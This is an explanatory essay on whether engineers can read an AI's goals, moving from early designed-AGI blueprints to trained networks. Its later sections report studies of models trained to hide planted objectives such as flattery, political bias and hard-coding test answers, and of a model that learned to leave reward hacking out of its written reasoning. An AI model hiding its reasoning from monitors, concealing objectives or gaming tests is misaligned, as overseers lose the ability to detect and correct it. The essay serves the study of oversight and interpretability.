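Yudkowsky had told Loosemore that he had renounced "blind exploration" and now meant to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it, but this aim did not show that anyone could achieve it. Michael Wilson (2005), a supporter of the Singularity Institute's approach, gave a better reply in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*. He agreed that predicting everything about an AGI would be impossible, but argued that its designers needed to predict only that whatever it was optimising for would stay within certain bounds, however surprising its behaviour and thoughts might be.

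The Game of Life shows that a person can, in principle, prove a limited fact about a system she can't predict. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will eventually die out. But a person can still prove that no influence crosses the grid faster than one cell per step, because each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours.

That fact is easy to prove because it follows almost directly from the rules. The claim "This system will keep trying to benefit humans" depends on learned concepts, where Loosemore expected the trouble. Wilson hoped to solve this by restricting how components could interact, so that any combination of sound parts would also be sound. He thought this was probably possible with unlimited computing power, but did not know whether a practical design existed. In October, when Loosemore dismissed the effort as armchair speculation, Wilson replied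 that he had no finished theory but that the institute was making steady progress toward one.

Even if Loosemore was right, engineers could still learn about a designed AI by running it and watching. But they could do the same with an evolved AI, so the designed AI would lose much of its special advantage, which was that people could understand it from its plan.

### Goals that stay readable as the system changes

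The main objection to this premise is Goertzel's argument about goal drift. Yudkowsky's main reply was that an AI would judge every revision by its current goal. *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* quotes an exchange in which Brian Atkins made a similar point. If an AI wants only to make paper clips, he asked, where in its software does it decide to override that goal? His opponent answered that such an AI would also understand its desires and the modules that cause them. That understanding would enable the AI to change its goals, but it doesn't supply the motive Atkins was asking for.

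Goertzel had also pointed out that a goal's meaning can shift without any decision to change it. Herd and colleagues call this "representation drift", as opposed to "motivation drift", in which an agent comes to want different things. A person who decides that cows count as pets may start protecting cows, although her rule about protecting pets has not changed. Engineers can prevent motivation drift by fixing the goals, but this makes representation drift more dangerous, because the wording stays the same while the system's understanding of it changes.

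Human values may be more stable because they are less neatly organized. Herd and colleagues use the example of a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. He first valued this because of his religion, but came to value it directly too. If an AI had many overlapping values of this kind, they might survive a change in any one concept, but the overlap would also make them harder to inspect than a single supergoal.

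Yudkowsky relied very little on engineers reading an AI's goals as they changed. He hoped that any AI with a sound starting core would correct its programmers' mistakes and reach the same goals, so that different teams would all end up building "*the* Friendly AI". Their only choice would be whether to build a Friendly one. If that were true, nobody would need to read the later goals. But engineers would then have to trust the process that produced those goals, when the argument was that they could check the goals themselves.

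### Engineers who can judge what they read

Yudkowsky noted that when a sceptic describes an AI destroying humanity to prove a theorem, everyone in the audience immediately knows that this is unfriendly. People can evidently recognise some bad outcomes. He also wrote that twenty futurists asked to define Friendly behaviour would give twenty different answers.

A bad outcome is easier to recognise than a bad goal. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" looks harmless when written down. Yudkowsky explained that a programmer who makes it a supergoal leaves out her own reasons for wanting the proof, including that she wants somebody to be alive to read it. An engineer who inspects the goal later is likely to fill in those reasons herself without noticing that the AI lacks them.

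Storing the reasons along with the goal, as Yudkowsky proposed, would help with this but would not settle which reasons are good. Wilson treated that as a separate problem from verifying an AI's structure. He supported Yudkowsky's work on structure but was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about what a Friendly AI should want.

### When the concept "human" changes

Suppose a hospital runs an AI whose goal slot contains "benefit humans". The AI learned the concept "human" from staff, visitors and patients. After a year it has reorganised its concepts, and "human" now covers things that respond when spoken to. The concept still fits nearly everyone the AI meets, but it leaves out unconscious patients.

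As with the drifting Friendliness node that Goertzel described, the engineer can still find the slot that holds the goal but can no longer tell what the goal is by reading it. The printed text is the same as last year's, but the words no longer mean what the engineer thinks they mean.

Causal visibility can also remain. If the design works as intended, she can trace any of the AI's actions, such as moving a nurse away from an unconscious patient, back through a chain of predictions to "benefit humans". The trace is accurate because the goal, as the AI now understands it, did cause the action. This makes the case worse, because she may take the trace as proof that the AI is Friendly.

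She could test the concept directly by showing the AI people and asking whether they are human. If one person in 500 is unconscious and she picks 300 at random, the chance that her sample includes no unconscious patient is

(499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

She is therefore slightly more likely than not to miss the problem. She will find it at once if she thinks of testing unconscious patients, but nothing in the design prompts her to do so. A change in the concept also doesn't show that something has gone wrong. If the AI had begun with a concept learned only from adults and later extended it to babies, the printouts would also have matched, and the change would have been an improvement.

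Some critics thought that a capable AI would not make such a mistake. Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk*, called it contradictory to suppose that an AI could take control of the galaxy but not tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that an AI with such a flaw would detect it immediately. Herd and colleagues reply that an AI can't apply all its intelligence to its goals if a human-coded motivation system directs that intelligence. The hospital's AI might know that doctors count unconscious patients as human and still act on its own concept of a human.

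Whether that knowledge would matter depends on the design. Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to treat its goal as an estimate of what its programmers meant, so the doctors' usage would be evidence of an error. If this worked, the AI would report the problem before the engineer found it. In Novamente, the doctors' usage would be one more set of links in the network, and the design did not require the system to use them to correct the concept in its goal.

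### How far each design satisfies the argument

| Premise | Yudkowsky's design | Novamente |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote the component | At first; later the AI may rewrite it | Yes for the basic goals, no for those in maps |
| They can read its content | The wording, confidence and reasons, but not all the concepts | Yes for the mathematically defined values, mostly no for life and happiness |
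| The content drives behaviour | In the ideal version; a real system would take shortcuts | Only partly, by design |
| This lasts | Not shown, and the content is meant to change | Not shown, and Goertzel doubted it |
| Engineers can judge the content | Only in clear cases | Only in clear cases |

At launch, both designs roughly satisfy the premise about who wrote the component. Only Yudkowsky's design aims to make the stated goal drive everything. Novamente is the only one with values that an engineer could read completely, but those values give the least guidance on how to treat people. Neither design guarantees the last two premises. The conclusion requires all five, so it does not follow for either system.

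### Transparent, or only easier to inspect

It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a designed AI might be easier to inspect than an evolved or trained one, even if it is far from transparent. In the hospital, the engineer at least knows that the AI has a goal about humans and that "human" is a concept worth testing. If the AI had evolved, she would first have to discover whether it had any such goal. Yudkowsky's AI would also have kept its reasons, and Novamente would have kept its links and types of Atom, which would give an inspector somewhere to start.

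The size of this advantage is uncertain because nobody had finished a designed AGI to compare with anything else. The advantage would shrink as learned material came to outweigh what people had written, which the designers of both systems expected. Readable labels can also mislead, as "benefit humans" does in the hospital example.

The advantage also matters only if somebody builds the designed system first. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, compared safe AI to autopilot software. He said that engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a very different architecture from those who want to solve a problem with as little design effort as possible. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge". Yudkowsky had seen the same difficulty in 2001. He expected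 a well-designed project to beat an evolutionary one with equal computing power, but warned that evolution was academically popular and that its projects might have ten times the money and hardware. He wrote that with enough computing power, their builders might not need a complete theory of intelligence.

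## What became of the expectation when AI was trained instead of designed

Companies now build the most capable AI systems by training large neural networks, so nobody writes down the goals these systems end up with. Yudkowsky had turned against much of his early work well before this approach succeeded. On his homepage, he warned readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*, as the work of a different person with the same name.

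### Yudkowsky's judgement of his early designs

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his own mistakes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described his 2001 self as fighting a rearguard action against the truth. When somebody challenged his plan, he found a new justification for it and never said outright that he had been wrong. He had also come to believe that LOGI, which he had thought was about AI, was mostly about how human intelligence evolved.

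He was most critical of his own confidence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that even after he took up Friendly AI, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure", and he compared himself to a teenager who does not wear a seat belt. He changed his mind when he began to think of an AI as an optimisation process, something that steers the world toward whatever its criterion ranks highest. Such a process satisfies even a badly chosen criterion, because nothing about optimising for it would reveal the mistake.

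Yudkowsky did not withdraw the idea that a designed goal is easier to read than an evolved one, but he wanted much more than readability. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, also from 2008, he hoped for an AI whose designers could guarantee that its internal criterion for choosing actions would hold through a billion self-modifications. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might drift until it became competent enough to guarantee its own changes, and would then freeze wherever they happened to be. This scenario combines Goertzel's fear of drift with Yudkowsky's own earlier fear that an AI would lock in a mistake.

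He had never denied that training or evolution could produce a powerful AI, so the success of neural networks doesn't show that he forecast wrongly.

### Architecture or accumulated content

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one project with a clever design could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it, but Yudkowsky thought it was possible. He expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human while using less data and computing, so a few programmers could teach it what it needed early on, and a large pool of electronic data could supply the rest later.

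Hanson thought intelligence depends mostly on accumulating a great deal of knowledge and many small tools. He admired Lenat's Cyc project for that reason, and he dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

The debate over whether an AI's abilities come mostly from its architecture or its content was about the speed of progress, but the answer also affects how much an inspector can learn. If those abilities come mostly from the architecture, an engineer who understands it understands much of the mind. Otherwise, she has to read the content, which she could have done in Cyc because people entered its statements by hand.

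Large language models don't fit Hanson's or Yudkowsky's expectations very well. Their developers fed raw text into a fairly uniform architecture, and it worked far better than Hanson expected. But this took far more text and computing than a small pool of teachers could have provided. Yudkowsky was describing a well-designed mind, and nobody has built one to compare with these models. The content mattered a great deal, and training stored it in weights, where it is much harder to read than a statement in Cyc.

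### Transparency as a requirement

By the 2010s, writers on AI safety were treating transparency as a requirement for AI in general. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) imagines a bank that uses a machine learning program to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program is not given applicants' race. But the program's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when investigators submit ten equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

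If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it judges applicants as it does. If it is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of explicit questions, an auditor might discover that it uses past addresses to mark down applicants who have lived in poor areas. No programmer wrote a rule about race in either version, so even with the decision tree, the auditor still has to recognise that the addresses act as a proxy for race.

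Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted people to verify what an AGI was trying to do, because nobody could check its behaviour in every situation beforehand. They used Deep Blue as their example. Its programmers knew it was trying to win, even though they could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as it did. The example makes clear why readable goals would be valuable, but it leaves open how anyone would read the goals of a system more complex than a chess program.

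Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the engineering side in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He summarised what he called a common view, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it and that being able to inspect it allows further checks. But the most useful methods tend to be the hardest to inspect.

He compared three families of methods. In logic-based AI, people usually write the statements by hand, and the logic gives each one a precise meaning. In a neural network, the behaviour is spread across weights that mean little to an observer. Evolved programs are often long and contain irrelevant pieces, and it can be almost impossible to find the functional part by hand.

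Logic-based systems also allow formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to flight controls, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems. But it is slow, and the proof protects only against hazards that somebody thought to put in the specification. In one project often cited as a major success, engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

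Muehlhauser then questioned the view he had summarised. A system with 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, which links events by probabilities, but he was not sure this would hold with 100,000 rules or nodes. People can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to something. He also wondered how much transparency comes from the system and how much from the software used to inspect it.

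He writes in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network. This is especially relevant to Novamente, whose Atoms are mostly unlabelled.

### Where the expectation came from

The expectation that people could read an AI's motives is older than the blueprints, which probably did little to create it. Muehlhauser quoted Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, who wrote in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans would stay in control. He also quoted a 1988 argument that a theory written as logical axioms is open to examination, and a 1996 complaint that neural networks and evolved programs seem inscrutable almost by definition. His review does not cite LOGI, *Creating Friendly AI* or Novamente, even though he ran the institute that had published Yudkowsky's book. He relied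 mostly on safety engineers and researchers in logic and machine learning.

Programmers have an even simpler reason to expect it. When a program does something odd, they open the source code and find the line responsible. Voss's praise for documentation and separable modules came from that experience.

Utility theory supplied another part of the expectation, the idea that a mind has a goal separate from its beliefs. Its standard formula, like the one in LOGI, multiplies the probability of each outcome, P, by its value, U. If an agent believes that treatment A has a 90 percent chance of curing a patient and treatment B a 20 percent chance, and a cure is worth 10, then A scores 9 and B scores 2, so it chooses A. If a cure is worth −10 instead, the scores become −9 and −2, so the agent chooses B, even though its beliefs are the same. Someone who pictures a mind this way will naturally want to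 look at U to find its goal.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The utility function U can describe the agent's choices without being stored anywhere inside it, so the theorem does not guarantee that there is a U to inspect. Yudkowsky's second thermostat, which switches at 72 and 74 degrees and may contain no number 73, is a small example.

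The blueprints turned this abstract division into parts that engineers could imagine building. Novamente had a type of Atom for goals, and Yudkowsky's design recorded the reasons behind each goal. Yudkowsky also kept the demand that safety shape the whole design from the start. In the 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he said he knew of no technique for getting a Friendly AI out of a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff". He thought such a technique might be possible, but that counting on it was too optimistic.

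Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and Hibbard helped write a 2016 article that called for a different kind of transparency, openness about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard acknowledged that companies and governments would fear losing a competitive advantage, but thought the stakes outweighed that. Developers could meet much of this demand by publishing what they built a system for and how, even if they couldn't read its goals. The public would then learn about the developers' motives but could not be sure that the system shared them.

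### Grown or crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people grow modern AIs rather than craft them. Engineers write the training program and choose the data. Afterwards they can print every weight and explain how training adjusted it, but they may have little idea why those numbers produce a particular answer.

If this is right, the first problem is component visibility, because nobody wrote a goal slot and nobody knows in advance whether the network has anything that works like one. Rewarding the right behaviour also does not determine which goals the network will acquire, a problem researchers came to call inner alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares compared training to evolution, which favoured those of our ancestors who found energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweetness, and eventually invented sucralose,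 which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have had trouble predicting that.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* supports this view with a 2023 statement by two leading OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that techniques such as training on human feedback depend on people's ability to supervise the AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

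Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1 percent, as the researcher Steven Byrnes noted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can measure and change every part of one. Nobody can do that with a human brain, so parents and employers have to rely on words, rewards and punishments.

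Training shows what they had in mind. Developers define a loss L, a number that is higher when the network's output is worse. Software then calculates how much L would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If a weight is 0.50, the derivative ∂L/∂w is 2, and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The software updates billions of weights this way at once, and the developers do not need to know what any of them represents.

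Some critics took "white box" to mean that people could understand the network, and objected that they mostly could not. Pope replied in a comment on *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* that the point was about optimising networks and had almost nothing to do with interpretability research. Belrose wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* that her and Pope's arguments did not depend on AGI resembling a language model, as long as developers used white-box optimisation to align it. Even if developers could only write prompts, she thought, they would be better off than with humans because they could run many controlled experiments.

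Belrose and Pope argued that developers can correct a goal without finding it. This seriously challenges the assumption behind the hand-designed architectures, because Yudkowsky and Goertzel wanted to know where a goal was so that people could correct it.

However, the correction works only through the loss. Suppose two networks give identical answers on every training example, but one would behave badly in a situation that training never included. If the loss depends only on those answers, it is the same for both networks, so it cannot favour the safe one. Belrose and Pope still expected training to dismantle a secret plan, because the parts of the network that supported it could be put to better use.

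Byrnes objected that a person can hold a secret desire for years, and think millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting that desire. Belrose was puzzled by the comparison. It is loose, since nobody adjusts a person's synapses to lower a measured loss, but it counts against any general claim that learning removes motives that rarely affect behaviour. Researchers have to measure how strongly training removes such motives from a network.

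Testing a network in more situations would help. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in 2025 against the comparison with evolution, arguing that AI developers, unlike evolution, try to get the behaviour they want in new environments. The reply that *Quick takes* had given two years earlier still applies. Developers can use simulations to test their theory of how an AI will behave, but the real test comes when the AI first sees a genuine way to subvert humanity. If the theory fails then, they may not get to retrain the AI.

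### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers have since tested how well people and software can find an objective that a trained model is hiding. The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate answers during training. The researchers had written fictional documents describing odd biases in these programs, such as a bias toward recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

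Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and the team that failed did not.

This is good evidence that the content of a trained system's motives can be partly visible. The teams could state the model's objective even though no programmer had entered it in a goal slot. But part of their success may have come from searching the training data, which contained documents describing the preferences the model had learned. For an objective that nobody intended, there might be no such documents.

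Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour into some copies with example conversations and into others with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

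The investigator could chat with a model and use one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
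| Chat, plus summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that puts opening words in the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's weights. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation was especially useful for investigating the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies.

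Tools that look inside the model did help in some cases. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this behaviour in 1 run out of 16 by chatting and in 8 out of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, because it showed features about AI governance. This is some evidence of component visibility as well as content visibility, since the features are identifiable parts of the network's activity. However, two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 runs out of 16 on the same model.

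The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, then had further training that explicitly penalised confessions. On models with that stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse on average with the inside tools than with chat alone.

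Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Lenat's team had likewise read EURISKO's self-promoting rule without seeing what it did.

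These tests provide little evidence about causal visibility. A successful investigator has found one behaviour that somebody planted, but has not shown that nothing else drives the model. Sheshadri and colleagues noted that their models may have kept other quirks from their original training.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to models whose bad behaviour arises by accident. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, and real audits could well be harder than the table suggests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour with controlled experiments, likewise treats it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

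### Reading what a model writes

Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. It resembles the readable thought log that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, except that the model writes it without a separate subsystem to translate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called it a unique opportunity to watch for an intention to misbehave, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

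Google has published an example of how developers can damage the visibility of an AI's motives. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for its new model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details of the example. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, developers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning as well as to the answers. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task.

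According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

As a rough estimate, if the 26 percent rise reflects an equal rise in actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its conduct was getting worse.

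In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this is one small run and one comparison, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

The result mainly concerns causal visibility. A reader could still understand the reasoning, but it more often left out something that had shaped the answer. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

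Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs. One is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, because a monitor cannot read unwritten steps. The other is how well the model can control its written reasoning, which could let it leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text produced by other models. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent.

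Developers can also miss the second warning sign if they have no test for it. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist yet.

Britain's AI Security Institute has watched for the same trend in models it tests before release. In May 2026 its researchers published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December they had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

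Korbak and colleagues had advised developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. OpenAI's findings suggest that following this advice will be difficult, because better text prediction and reinforcement learning are also among the main ways developers make models more capable.
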